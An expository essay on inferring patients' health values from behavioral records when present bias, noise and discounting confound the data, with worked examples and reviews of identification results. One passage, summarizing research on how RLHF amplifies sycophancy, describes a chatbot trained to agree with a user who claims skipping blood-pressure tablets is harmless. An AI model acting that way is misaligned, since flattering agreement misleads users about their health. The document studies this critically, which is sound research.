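This is the logit formula, called softmax in machine learning. The patient takes the tablet on 50% of days when $x$ is 0, 73% when $x$ is 1 and 95% when $x$ is 3.

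Economists and machine learning researchers arrived at this formula separately (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), and they interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, and the choices look random only because the person knows things the observer doesn't, for example that their stomach is upset today. In the machine learning version, the randomness is part of how the person chooses.

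Developers use the same formula to train chatbots on people's comparisons of two answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that the formula treats every departure from what people really prefer as uniform noise. Noise averages out over many choices, but present bias doesn't, because it pushes choices in the same direction each time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a person's choices would fit the formula perfectly only if they knew exactly what each option was worth. Patients in their first weeks on a new drug don't know exactly what taking it is worth to them, so their choices won't fit perfectly.

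Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) made this assumption in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to attendance records from 1,026 courses of care at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. They assumed that patients were very far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.999 per appointment, and interpreted the fitted rewards as preferences. The rewards were −0.76 for in-person appointments, −0.71 for video appointments and +0.95 for discharge. They concluded from these values that patients want to leave the health system promptly.

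That may be true, but patients who want treatment and keep putting off the trip would also miss appointments, and this model cannot represent them. The study also found that the 30 patients who needed an interpreter "preferred" in-person appointments. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that connecting to a video call is hard without an interpreter in the room, which would mean that the model counts an obstacle as a preference.

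### Three patients with the same log

Suppose three patients each take a daily tablet on 45% of days. Let $c$ be the burden of taking it today, and let $b$ now stand for the later benefit, as the patient would weigh it by their own long-run standard. Present bias shrinks the benefit to $\beta b$ when the time comes, so

$$P(\text{take}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta b - c)}}.$$

Patient A is present-biased, Patient B cares little about the benefit, and Patient C has bad side effects.

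| Patient | β | b | c | βb − c | Days taken | Benefit the learner infers | True worth of a tablet (b − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 45% | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 45% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 45% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A learner that assumes no present bias and a burden of 1 solves $b - 1 = -0.2$ and infers a benefit of 0.8 for all three. This is right for B, but A and C value the benefit at 2. A longer log would only make the learner more confident in its estimate of 0.8, because it would measure the 45% more precisely.

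Each tablet is worth 1 by A's long-run standard, but the learner calculates its value as −0.2. A system that relied on this estimate would have no reason to help A take more tablets and might even suggest stopping.

The learner happens to be right about C's current drug, which is worth −0.2 because its side effects are so bad. But its estimate would harm C if a gentler drug were available with the same benefit and a burden of 1. That drug would be worth 1 to C, who would take it on 73% of days, but the learner would value it at −0.2 and not recommend it. The learner would reject any treatment with this benefit and a burden above 0.8, though C would be better off taking any with a burden below 2.

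A designer who knows about present bias could make the opposite mistake by assuming that every patient has a $\beta$ of 0.4. The learner then solves $0.4b - 1 = -0.2$ and infers a benefit of 2 for everyone, which is right for A but wrong for B. It mistakes B's sensible decision to skip a tablet for a lapse.

To compare the two mistakes, suppose a support program could raise adherence from 45% to 73% of days, the rate at which A would take the tablet without present bias. If the randomness in people's choices is just error, each extra tablet is worth 1 to A and −0.2 to B. A gains 0.28 a day from the program and B loses only 0.06, so enrolling everyone seems fairly safe.

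The result changes if the economists are right that the randomness reflects things the log doesn't record. Patients then tend to skip the tablet on the days when it suits them least, and the program makes them take it on some of those days. A's gain falls to about 0.17 a day and B's loss rises to about 0.16, before counting any annoyance from the program. Neglecting A is then about as harmful as pressuring B. The bottle log can't show which account of the randomness is correct.

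The best help also depends on the cause. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) model people doing tasks such as physical therapy, which take effort now and bring benefits later. They compare two people who discount the future very heavily. If the person finds the exercises mildly unpleasant, the best plan is to make them easier from the start. If the person finds them very unpleasant, the best plan is to wait until the last step before recovery and then encourage the person to think about the future, presumably because earlier help wouldn't change the decision.

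Nofshin and colleagues call a person's way of deciding "maladapted" if it doesn't lead to the person's stated goal. That seems right for A. But if B agreed to the treatment only to please the doctor, a system built on this definition would keep trying to correct B's decision-making when nothing is wrong with it.

One response to biased choices is to give them less weight. Horter and colleagues do this when training a reward model, using a language model to identify human answers that are likely to reflect a cognitive bias. This worked in their tests even when about three quarters of the training answers were biased, because the remaining answers still indicated the correct preferences.

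Relying on unbiased choices would not work for A, who faces the same temptation every morning, because the log contains none. Assuming that A's choices are noisier makes the estimate worse. If the learner halves its estimate of how closely A's choices follow A's values, it solves $0.5(b - 1) = -0.2$ and infers a benefit of 0.6, even further from the true value of 2. A model that explicitly includes present bias could estimate A's benefit correctly, but it needs some way to tell A from B and C.

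### How the mistake compounds

The mistake can grow when software acts on what it has learned. Suppose a clinic's software directs reminders and help with refills to the patients who seem to value treatment most. It withdraws some help from A, which raises A's burden from 1 to 1.3, and A now takes the tablet on 38% of days. The software still assumes a burden of 1, so it infers a benefit of 0.5 and withdraws more help. A's burden rises to 1.5, adherence falls to 33%, and the inferred benefit falls to 0.3.

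A still values the benefit at 2, but each new batch of data seems to confirm that the software was right to give up. (A system can also change what people want, which is a different problem.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a media platform can mistake what its users choose for what they value, even when its only goal is to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

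In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post or video, there is a chance $p$ that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while it is still interested, and the chance that it remains interested after each item is $q$. Each item also takes up time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items per session is

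$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the session is worth, to the considered side,

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The platform can measure $T$ but not $S$. In the table, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
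| Harder still | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |

The platform can't tell the second and third rows apart, because sessions lengthen from five items to six in both, but the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions are longest when the user gets nothing from them. If the content becomes any harder to put down, the user's considered side decides to quit "cold turkey", and the platform loses what looked like its most satisfied user.

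Kleinberg and colleagues allow that tempting content can be good for users. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, longer sessions can mean happier users, up to a point. They also distinguish temptation from addiction, in which past use changes the body and therefore the value of later use.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find a similar result for chatbots in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When the people who rate answers slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and training the chatbot to score well amplifies it. In their model, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is how hard the developers optimize.

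Suppose a user tells a chatbot that missing a week of blood-pressure tablets does no harm, and before this training the chatbot agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing earns a reward only 0.5 higher than correcting the user, training raises that rate to 40% when $\lambda$ is 2 and 83% when $\lambda$ is 6. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted chatbot behavior in every setup they tried.

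### What users can do about it

Users might be able to correct a system by changing how they respond to it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines how far ahead they would have to look to do so. In the paper's model, the user's considered side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm is optimized for long engagement, so it favors a tempting item over a better one. The user can change this by refusing the tempting item, but must then give up something mildly enjoyable now for better recommendations later.

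Let $r_b$ be the reward from the better item and $r_a$ the smaller reward from the tempting one. When the algorithm's other users mostly like the tempting item, refusing it is worthwhile only if the user looks ahead more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

interactions. If the rewards are 1 and 0.8, the user has to look more than five interactions ahead. If they are 1 and 0.95, the figure is 20. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm goes on recommending it.

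A small, costly signal makes this easier. Suppose the user can click a button to show that they don't want an item, at a cost of $k$, and let $m$ be the length of time the better item holds the user's attention, as a share of the time the tempting one does. The horizon falls to

$$\frac{r_b - (m\,r_a - k)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0.8, $m$ of 0.5 and $k$ of 0.1, the user has to look only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of five. The click helps because the algorithm can use it to learn what kind of user this is, so the user doesn't have to show this through refusals alone.

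These models are theoretical, and they describe media platforms and chatbots, not medical care. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each item is and that the algorithm knows their strategies, neither of which is likely in a clinic. The usual problem with media is overconsumption, whereas patients often take too little of their medicine. A health system can also measure blood pressure or ask patients what they want, so it doesn't have to rely on engagement. And a patient can't safely refuse a needed drug just to influence what an algorithm recommends.

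A rise in a behavioral measure can accompany either a gain or a loss for the person. A low-salt diet app that sends reminders when people are likely to open it could get more openings by becoming more useful or just by becoming harder to ignore. Giving people an easy way to explain their choices can also help a great deal. A button that let patients mark a missed dose as "forgot", "felt ill" or "decided not to" would help separate these reasons, which pill-bottle data cannot do, however much is collected. Shirali gives a therapy chatbot as an example of a system that could keep users talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. Its users might also need a way to say that they continued a conversation they did not want.

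### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behavior is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave one of the first general answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the model and the real person can, in the worst case, produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and the researchers think this is unlikely to happen in practice.

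They also proved a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person less likely to choose it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the real person's behavior and the model's prediction, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

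Patient A's case is consistent with this result. A learner that assumes no present bias would predict that someone with A's values takes the tablet on 73% of days, but A takes it on 45%. The learner's estimate of A's values is far off because its model of A is badly wrong.

For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues limit the gap in behavior in terms of the error in the discount factor. If the learner assumes $\tilde\delta$ and the true factor is $\delta^*$, the gap is at most

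$$\frac{2\,n\,R}{(1-\tilde\delta)(1-\delta^*)}\,|\tilde\delta - \delta^*|,$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions and $R$ is the largest possible reward. This limit can be too loose to be useful. In the Brisbane study, $n$ was 2, $R$ was 1 and the assumed factor was 0.999. If patients' true factor was 0.9, the limit is about 4,000. But the gap is less than 3 even between a patient who attends 95% of appointments and a model that predicts 5%, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

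Hong and colleagues also tested their ideas on simulated people in simple navigation games and on recordings of 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The real players handled gravity badly and often crashed. The more closely the researchers' model matched how these people played, the more accurate the inferred reward became. This is encouraging, but in this experiment the researchers inferred only one number, the position of the landing pad. The simulated short-sighted people also had low discount factors rather than present bias, so they never reversed their plans.

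A later analysis by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, is more pessimistic. They argue that Hong and colleagues' measure of error is misleading, because two sets of rewards can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They use a measure that is 0 only when two sets of rewards produce the same ranking, and at most 1. By this measure, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an error of 0.5 in the inferred rewards, which they consider very large.

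Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95. Receiving 95 now and losing 100 one period later is then worth zero, so the learner can add this pair to its inferred rewards without changing the behavior it predicts. But if the person's true factor is 0.96, the pair is worth 95 − 96 = −1. The learner could add a million copies without changing its predictions, and these would outweigh everything the person cares about.

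By contrast, a wrong assumption about the amount of random error does not change the ranking. Halving the estimate of how closely A's choices follow A's values lowered the inferred benefit from 0.8 to 0.6, but skipping the tablet still ranked slightly above taking it. For a reliable ranking, how a model handles time therefore matters more than how much random error it assumes.

Skalse and Abate prove that large errors are possible, not that they are typical. Their result also depends on letting the learner consider almost any rewards. In the three-patient example, the learner can adjust only $b$, so it can't add strange pairs of gains and losses. Such a restriction protects against the worst errors only if the true rewards satisfy it. The learner's burden is also restricted, to a fixed value of 1, which is why it gets C wrong.

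*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes getting around the problem by observing people on tasks where researchers already know the rewards, and learning from these how behavior relates to rewards. This is easier in a game, where everyone knows that crashing is bad, than with blood-pressure tablets, where researchers would first need another way to find out how much each patient values avoiding a stroke.

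## Add present bias to the model, and see what the data still cannot tell

A learner that ignores present bias infers the wrong values for Patient A. An obvious remedy is to add present bias to the behavioral model and estimate it together with the patient's values. Computer scientists and economists have both tried this. Their models can identify some lapses that a simpler learner would mistake for expressions of the patient's values, but each relies on assumptions that records of behavior can't confirm.

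### Working backward from a planner

Evans and colleagues begin with a program that plans as an imperfect person might. Five unknowns describe the person:

- the utility $U$ of each outcome, meaning how much the person values it
- what the person believes, for example whether a shop is open
- the discount parameter $k$ (the program uses hyperbolic discounting, not the beta-delta model)
- a noise parameter $\alpha$, which is higher when choices follow values more closely
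- a type: no discounting, naive or sophisticated

The program gives each action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}$, where $EU$ is the action's expected utility. This is the logit formula again, except that $EU$ now includes the future. For an action $d$ steps away,

$$EU_d(a) = \frac{U(a)}{1+kd} + \text{the expected value of } EU_{d+1}(a'),$$

where $a'$ is whatever the person expects to do next. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict $a'$. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they look from here, at a distance of $d+1$ steps. A sophisticated planner knows that the options will be immediate by then, and predicts the choice with a delay of zero. Either way, the person's actual choice at each moment uses $d = 0$.

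The learner then runs this program in reverse with Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for one full description of the person, then

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each description was before the learner saw any actions. Evans and colleagues treat every value within a fixed range as equally likely. Their software weights each description in a grid of possible ones by how well it predicts the recorded actions. Adding up the weights gives the probability that the person values one thing over another.

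In the test scenarios, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had just wanted a donut. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut at close range. Beth wants the same things but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

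A patient who collects every refill but rarely opens the bottle may leave a record like Alice's, and one who asks for a monthly injection because they don't trust themselves to take daily tablets may leave one like Beth's.

In one example, a person chooses the donut shop twice and the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's long route. A model without present bias infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The model with present bias gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. That is only slightly better than even odds, and it depends partly on the prior. The probability rises if the learner assumes from the start that very noisy choices are less likely.

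### How people explain the same behavior

Because the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences to check the model against, Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

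In the second experiment, the judges had no information about the walker's beliefs or earlier lunches. Of the 71 people who wrote explanations, more mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about the closer donut shop, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that was closed. The model also ranked these explanations above present bias, because present bias produces such routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. A system that reads patients' records is likely to face the same ambiguity. A patient who goes to the pharmacy and returns without tablets may have lost their resolve, but the pharmacy may also have been out of stock.

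For the three-lunch example, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people it should be about 14, so the result is consistent with an even split. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model's inferences match people's, and people can be wrong about why someone else skipped a tablet.

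The method also needs records in which different descriptions predict different actions. The records of the three patients who each took 45% of their tablets don't meet this need. If the learner starts by giving present bias, indifference and side effects a probability of one third each, it will still give each one third after ten years of bottle openings, because all three predict the log equally well. If it ends up giving them unequal probabilities, the difference comes entirely from the prior.

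### Why simplicity does not settle it

A scientist faced with several explanations of the same facts often chooses the simplest. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for values. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, which appeared in 2018, they divide an explanation of behavior into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases). Many combinations produce exactly the same behavior. Three of them are absurd:

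- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, including skipping 55% of their tablets.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what they want least, and wants the opposite of everything they do.
- The person wants nothing, and their actions are mere habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. All three absurd explanations are very short, since each needs little more than a description of the behavior. The true explanation has to describe a person's values and biases separately, so it is probably longer. A preference for simplicity would then favor an absurd explanation over the true one.

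In the economists' version of the first absurd explanation, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always assign rewards this way. For a patient who takes 45% of their tablets, the reward is $\ln 0.45 = -0.80$ for taking one and $\ln 0.55 = -0.60$ for skipping. These rewards fit the patient's record perfectly, and the same method would fit any other record equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that an analyst has found someone's values.

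One could reply that nobody seriously considers anti-rational patients, and the model of Evans and colleagues does exclude them. It allows only a few familiar departures from rationality, which also rules out people who act from mere habit but not people who are perfectly rational. Limiting the possible biases is sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann would largely agree, since they conclude that learners need "normative" assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. But they argue that these assumptions can't come from the behavior itself. The contested cases in medicine are also much less absurd than an anti-rational patient. When a patient gives up chemotherapy, it isn't obvious from a log whether they are giving in to present discomfort or have decided how to spend their last year.

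Another reply is to learn people's biases from data instead of listing them in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people planned, some of them present-biased, and then used it to infer the people's rewards. They still had to add information from outside the behavior. One version of their method learned from tasks with known rewards, and the other assumed that people were close to rational.

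Learning the planner could give better estimates of rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but the method would still require known rewards or an assumption of near-rationality.

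### Knowing how someone discounts is not enough

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner cannot, in general, recover what a patient wants in the long run, even if it is given unlimited data and the exact degree of the patient's present bias.

In this example, a patient with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.9$ gives next month a weight of 0.54 compared with today. This month the patient decides whether to collect a refill, and next month, if the tablets are at home, whether to take them. The table shows two sets of rewards. In one, the patient values the drug but finds the pharmacy trip a nuisance. In the other, the patient slightly enjoys chatting with the pharmacist but dreads having the tablets at home as a constant reminder of being ill.

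| | Values the drug | Dreads having it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for collecting | −2 | +0.16 |
| Reward for taking the tablets | +3 | −1 |
| Reward for leaving them in the box | 0 | −4 |
| Reward for not collecting | 0 | 0 |
| Collecting, as it feels on the day | −2 + 0.54 × 3 = −0.38 | 0.16 − 0.54 × 1 = −0.38 |
| Collecting, by the long-run standard | −2 + 0.9 × 3 = +0.70 | 0.16 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.74 |

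Under the logit formula, both patients collect their refills 41% of the time and take the tablets 95% of the time when they have them, so no refill or pill-bottle record, however long, could distinguish them. Yet by the long-run standard, which uses $\delta$ and drops $\beta$, the patient who values the drug should collect it and the patient who dreads it shouldn't.

We can turn one set of rewards into the other in two steps. The first subtracts 4 from both options in the month when the tablets are at home, which doesn't change the choice between them. The second adds 0.54 × 4 = 2.16 to the reward for collecting. When deciding whether to collect, the patient gives next month a weight of 0.54, so the extra 2.16 exactly offsets the loss. The long-run standard gives next month a weight of 0.9, which makes the loss 3.6, more than the 2.16 added.

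Skalse and Abate call such changes "potential shaping". They prove that the behavior of a naive or sophisticated person identifies the person's rewards only up to changes of this kind. Let $d(t)$ be the weight the person gives to a reward $t$ steps away, with $d(0) = 1$, and suppose an analyst wants to know the best course of action under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. Unless

$$d(1) = \gamma,$$

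every set of rewards $R_1$ has a counterpart $R_2$ that produces the same behavior but a different best course of action. This holds in nearly every environment in which the person makes a series of choices with a definite end. All it requires is at least one situation that the person's actions can make more or less likely.

In the refill example, $d(1)$ is 0.54 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. This theorem would not apply if an analyst judged the patient by a discount factor of 0.54, but that standard gives the future very little weight. Another of their theorems shows that even with that factor, the same problem arises in some environments unless the person is an exponential discounter.

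The theorem also covers a patient with no present bias who discounts exponentially at 0.8 when the analyst judges by 0.9. The difficulty comes from judging someone by a different standard from the one that produced their choices, which anyone must do to learn what is best for a present-biased patient in the long run.

### What an anchor adds

Skalse and Abate allow almost any rewards, but an analyst who knows something about the rewards can infer more from behavior. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually choose one "anchor" action in every situation and assume its reward is known. If we assume that leaving the tablets in the box is worth 0, the table's second column is impossible and the patient must value the drug.

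But the anchor has to be correct, because a wrong one gives wrong rewards while the model still fits the behavior perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues that has a fairly convincing anchor. Readers who abandon a story get nothing more from it, so quitting has a reward of zero. A reward of zero is harder to justify for stopping a medicine, because the patient still has the disease and may feel relief, guilt or fear about no longer treating it.

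Some predictions don't need an anchor. Suppose the clinic offers the refill patient a payment worth 1 for collecting. Under both sets of rewards, the predicted collection rate rises from 41% to 65%, so an analyst can predict how the patient will respond without knowing whether the payment helps them.

Changing the consequences of the patient's actions can show whether the patient values the drug or dreads having it at home. Suppose the pharmacy starts delivering tablets to half of the patients who don't collect them. A patient who values the drug has less reason to make the trip, so the collection rate falls to 23%. A patient who dreads having the tablets at home might now get them anyway, so they have less reason to stay away and the rate rises to 47%. The old records support both predictions equally, but a trial of the delivery service would show which is right. As Rawat and Rust describe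 it, a proof by Cao and colleagues shows that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant, provided the analyst already knows how the person discounts.

### A factor that changes only the future

Analysts rarely know how someone discounts, and they cannot infer it from choices alone. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that once the analyst fixes an anchor action's reward at zero, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the choices perfectly for each pair of $\beta$ and $\delta$. The same records are therefore consistent with strong, mild or no present bias.

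Economists try to get around this with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor changes the future effects of an action but not its reward today. If people who differ only in this factor make different choices, they must care about the future, and the size of the difference shows how much.

Suppose two groups of women find a breast-cancer screening equally unpleasant. Because of their family histories, the future benefit of screening is 4 for one group and 2 for the other. If $g$ is the future benefit and $c$ the burden today, the logit formula gives

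$$\ln\frac{P(\text{attend})}{P(\text{skip})} = \beta\delta g - c.$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes $c$. If 75% of the first group attend and 50% of the second, the left-hand sides differ by $\ln 3 - \ln 1 = 1.10$. So $2\beta\delta = 1.10$, and $\beta\delta$ is 0.55. (In practice the analyst also has to estimate the future benefits. Abbring and colleagues do this by working backward from the last period, when there is no future left to consider and choices directly reveal how people value the options.)

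This gives the product of $\beta$ and $\delta$ but not each one separately. The women might be present-biased, with $\beta$ at 0.6 and $\delta$ at about 0.92, or they might be very impatient with no present bias. Separating $\beta$ from $\delta$ requires another exclusion restriction and at least three periods of data. In the simplest case, the restriction comes from a second variable that affects only what happens two periods from now, and the women make no choices in between. Their response to that variable then measures $\beta\delta^2$, and dividing by $\beta\delta$ gives $\delta$.

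| Measured βδ | Measured βδ² | Implied δ | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The rows show that small errors in measuring the second response noticeably change the estimated present bias, even if the analyst measures the first response perfectly.

### Mammograms

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) is the best-known attempt to do this with health data. It uses the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. The sample contained 7,021 women aged 51 to 64 who had never been diagnosed with cancer, and 12,307 pairs of consecutive interviews between 1996 and 2008. About 76% of the women had had a mammogram.

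In Fang and Wang's model, a mammogram has an immediate burden or reward that depends only on a woman's health and income. Its later benefits are lower chances of dying and of being in bad health two years later. For exclusion restrictions, they used facts that help predict a woman's future but that they assumed don't affect the immediate burden or reward: age, race, marriage, education, health insurance, her mother's education, and whether her mother was alive or had lived past 70. In a second version, they replaced the mother's details with the father's.

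| | Mother's details | Father's details |
|---|---|---|
| δ (per two years) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| β | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| β that women expect to have in future | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Screening rate that the model predicts | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| If women knew their own present bias | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| If women had no present bias | 82.0% | 81.0% |

The women in this model are present-biased and almost completely naive about it. Removing both the bias and the naivety would reduce missed screenings by about a quarter in the version with mothers' details and about a seventh in the version with fathers'. So even if the estimates are right, most missed mammograms have some other explanation.

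The estimates are open to doubt because health insurance is a poor exclusion restriction. It can make a mammogram cheaper today, and if insured women attend more often because they pay less, the model will attribute their attendance to concern for the future. Marriage may also make it easier to attend on the day, if a husband can drive or look after a grandchild.

The model's estimate of the benefits looks too high as well. In Fang and Wang's data, women who had mammograms had about 40% lower odds of dying from any cause within two years. But the paper cites an estimate that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer by 35% in women over 50, and screening can't plausibly prevent a larger share of all deaths than of breast-cancer deaths. Women who get mammograms are probably healthier or more careful in ways the survey doesn't measure. Because the model assumes that women know the true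 odds, it overstates the benefit they knowingly turn down when they skip a mammogram. This would tend to make women look less concerned about the future than they are.

Sampling error is another problem. Fang and Wang tested their method on simulated data in which the true $\beta$ was 0.6. With 12,500 observations, about as many as in the real study, their preferred method produced estimates that averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The simulated decision was simpler than the real one, so these figures are only a rough guide to the sampling error in the real study.

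### The gap in the proof

An estimate also needs a proof that no other values of $\beta$, $\delta$ and naivety would fit equally well. The published version of the study, Fang and Wang (2015), claimed to prove that the model was "generically identified", meaning that almost every data set the model could generate was consistent with only one set of parameter values.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's proof was incorrect and that their claim had no content. Fang and Wang had more equations than unknowns, but that does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. For example, if three receipts each show only the total price of the same two items, you have three equations and two unknown prices, but you still can't work out either price.

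A statement about "almost all" data can be true even if it fails in cases that have zero probability. Three totals picked at random would almost never be identical, so three identical receipts count as such an exception, and the item prices would be generically identified by Fang and Wang's definition. But this shop can produce only identical receipts, so the exception covers every case that matters, as it also does for Fang and Wang's claim.

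Abbring and Daljord called the identification of partially naive present bias an open question, but they did not show that other parameter values fit the mammogram data. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that Fang and Wang's model might well be identified, and cited a proof by Mahajan and colleagues for a three-period model of partially naive people under particular restrictions. So Fang and Wang's estimates could still be the only ones that fit the data, but Fang and Wang's proof doesn't show this.

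### What economists have proved since

Abbring and colleagues do have a valid result, but it applies only to fully sophisticated people. With two exclusion restrictions, and barring some special cases, only a finite number of pairs of $\beta$ and $\delta$ can fit the data. If there are $T$ periods and the restrictions apply in periods $t_a$ and $t_b$, there are at most

$$(T - t_a)(T - t_b)$$

such pairs. In their three-period example, only one pair fits. With ten periods and both restrictions in the first, the limit is 81, and each pair implies a different set of rewards. The true number may be much smaller, and further restrictions can reduce it. It can also be zero, in which case the data reject the model.

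Identification assumes unlimited data. Abbring and colleagues find that with limited data, analysts can estimate the product $\beta\delta$ precisely but not $\beta$ or $\delta$ alone, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects on choices. Their evidence comes from simulations and records of margarine purchases. For the margarine data, their exclusion restriction used the prices of rival brands, which don't affect how much you enjoy the brand you buy today but help predict what you would pay if you switched later. The 2025 version omits the margarine estimates because the surviving authors could no longer access the data.

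This result covers only sophisticated people, which is a problem for health systems because Fang and Wang's estimates suggest that women deciding about mammograms are almost entirely naive.

Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, still treats identification as a basic problem for both economics and machine learning. It describes much faster methods, including neural networks that can learn rewards from very detailed records. The largest published application used a 360-million-parameter model to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But the survey's general framework uses a single exponential discount factor, which analysts often treat as known. That may be reasonable for choosing a driving route, but it assumes away the main difficulty in learning what a patient wants from missed treatment.

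Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who willingly restrict their later choices. That requires new kinds of data, for example from asking people to choose in advance and again on the day.

### A checklist for analysts

An analyst who infers health values from behavior has to make most of the assumptions below, whether or not they are written down.

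| Assumption | What it settles | What to ask before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which biases are possible | Rules out some absurd explanations | Could a reasonable patient call this "bias" a preference? |
| Prior probabilities | Divides the credit between explanations that fit equally well | Does the conclusion change under a different prior? |
| An anchor action with a known reward | Fixes the level of rewards in each situation | Is skipping or stopping really neutral for this patient? |
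| Beliefs that match the true odds | Separates low value from low expectations | Does the patient know what the treatment does? Does the analyst? |
| An exclusion restriction | Shows how much people care about the future | Could this factor also change the cost or unpleasantness today? |
| Naive or sophisticated | Links expected future choices to present ones | Is there evidence of what the patient expects to do? |
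| A long-run discount factor | Defines what counts as best for the patient | Who chose it, and would the patient accept it? |

Most of these assumptions can affect the conclusion without making the model fit any worse. A report should therefore do more than give the best-fitting estimate:

- Show the inferred values for several levels of present bias, always including none. In the three-patient example, this assumption alone moved the inferred benefit from 0.8 to 2.
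- Report $\beta\delta$ as well as $\beta$, since the product may be much more precise.
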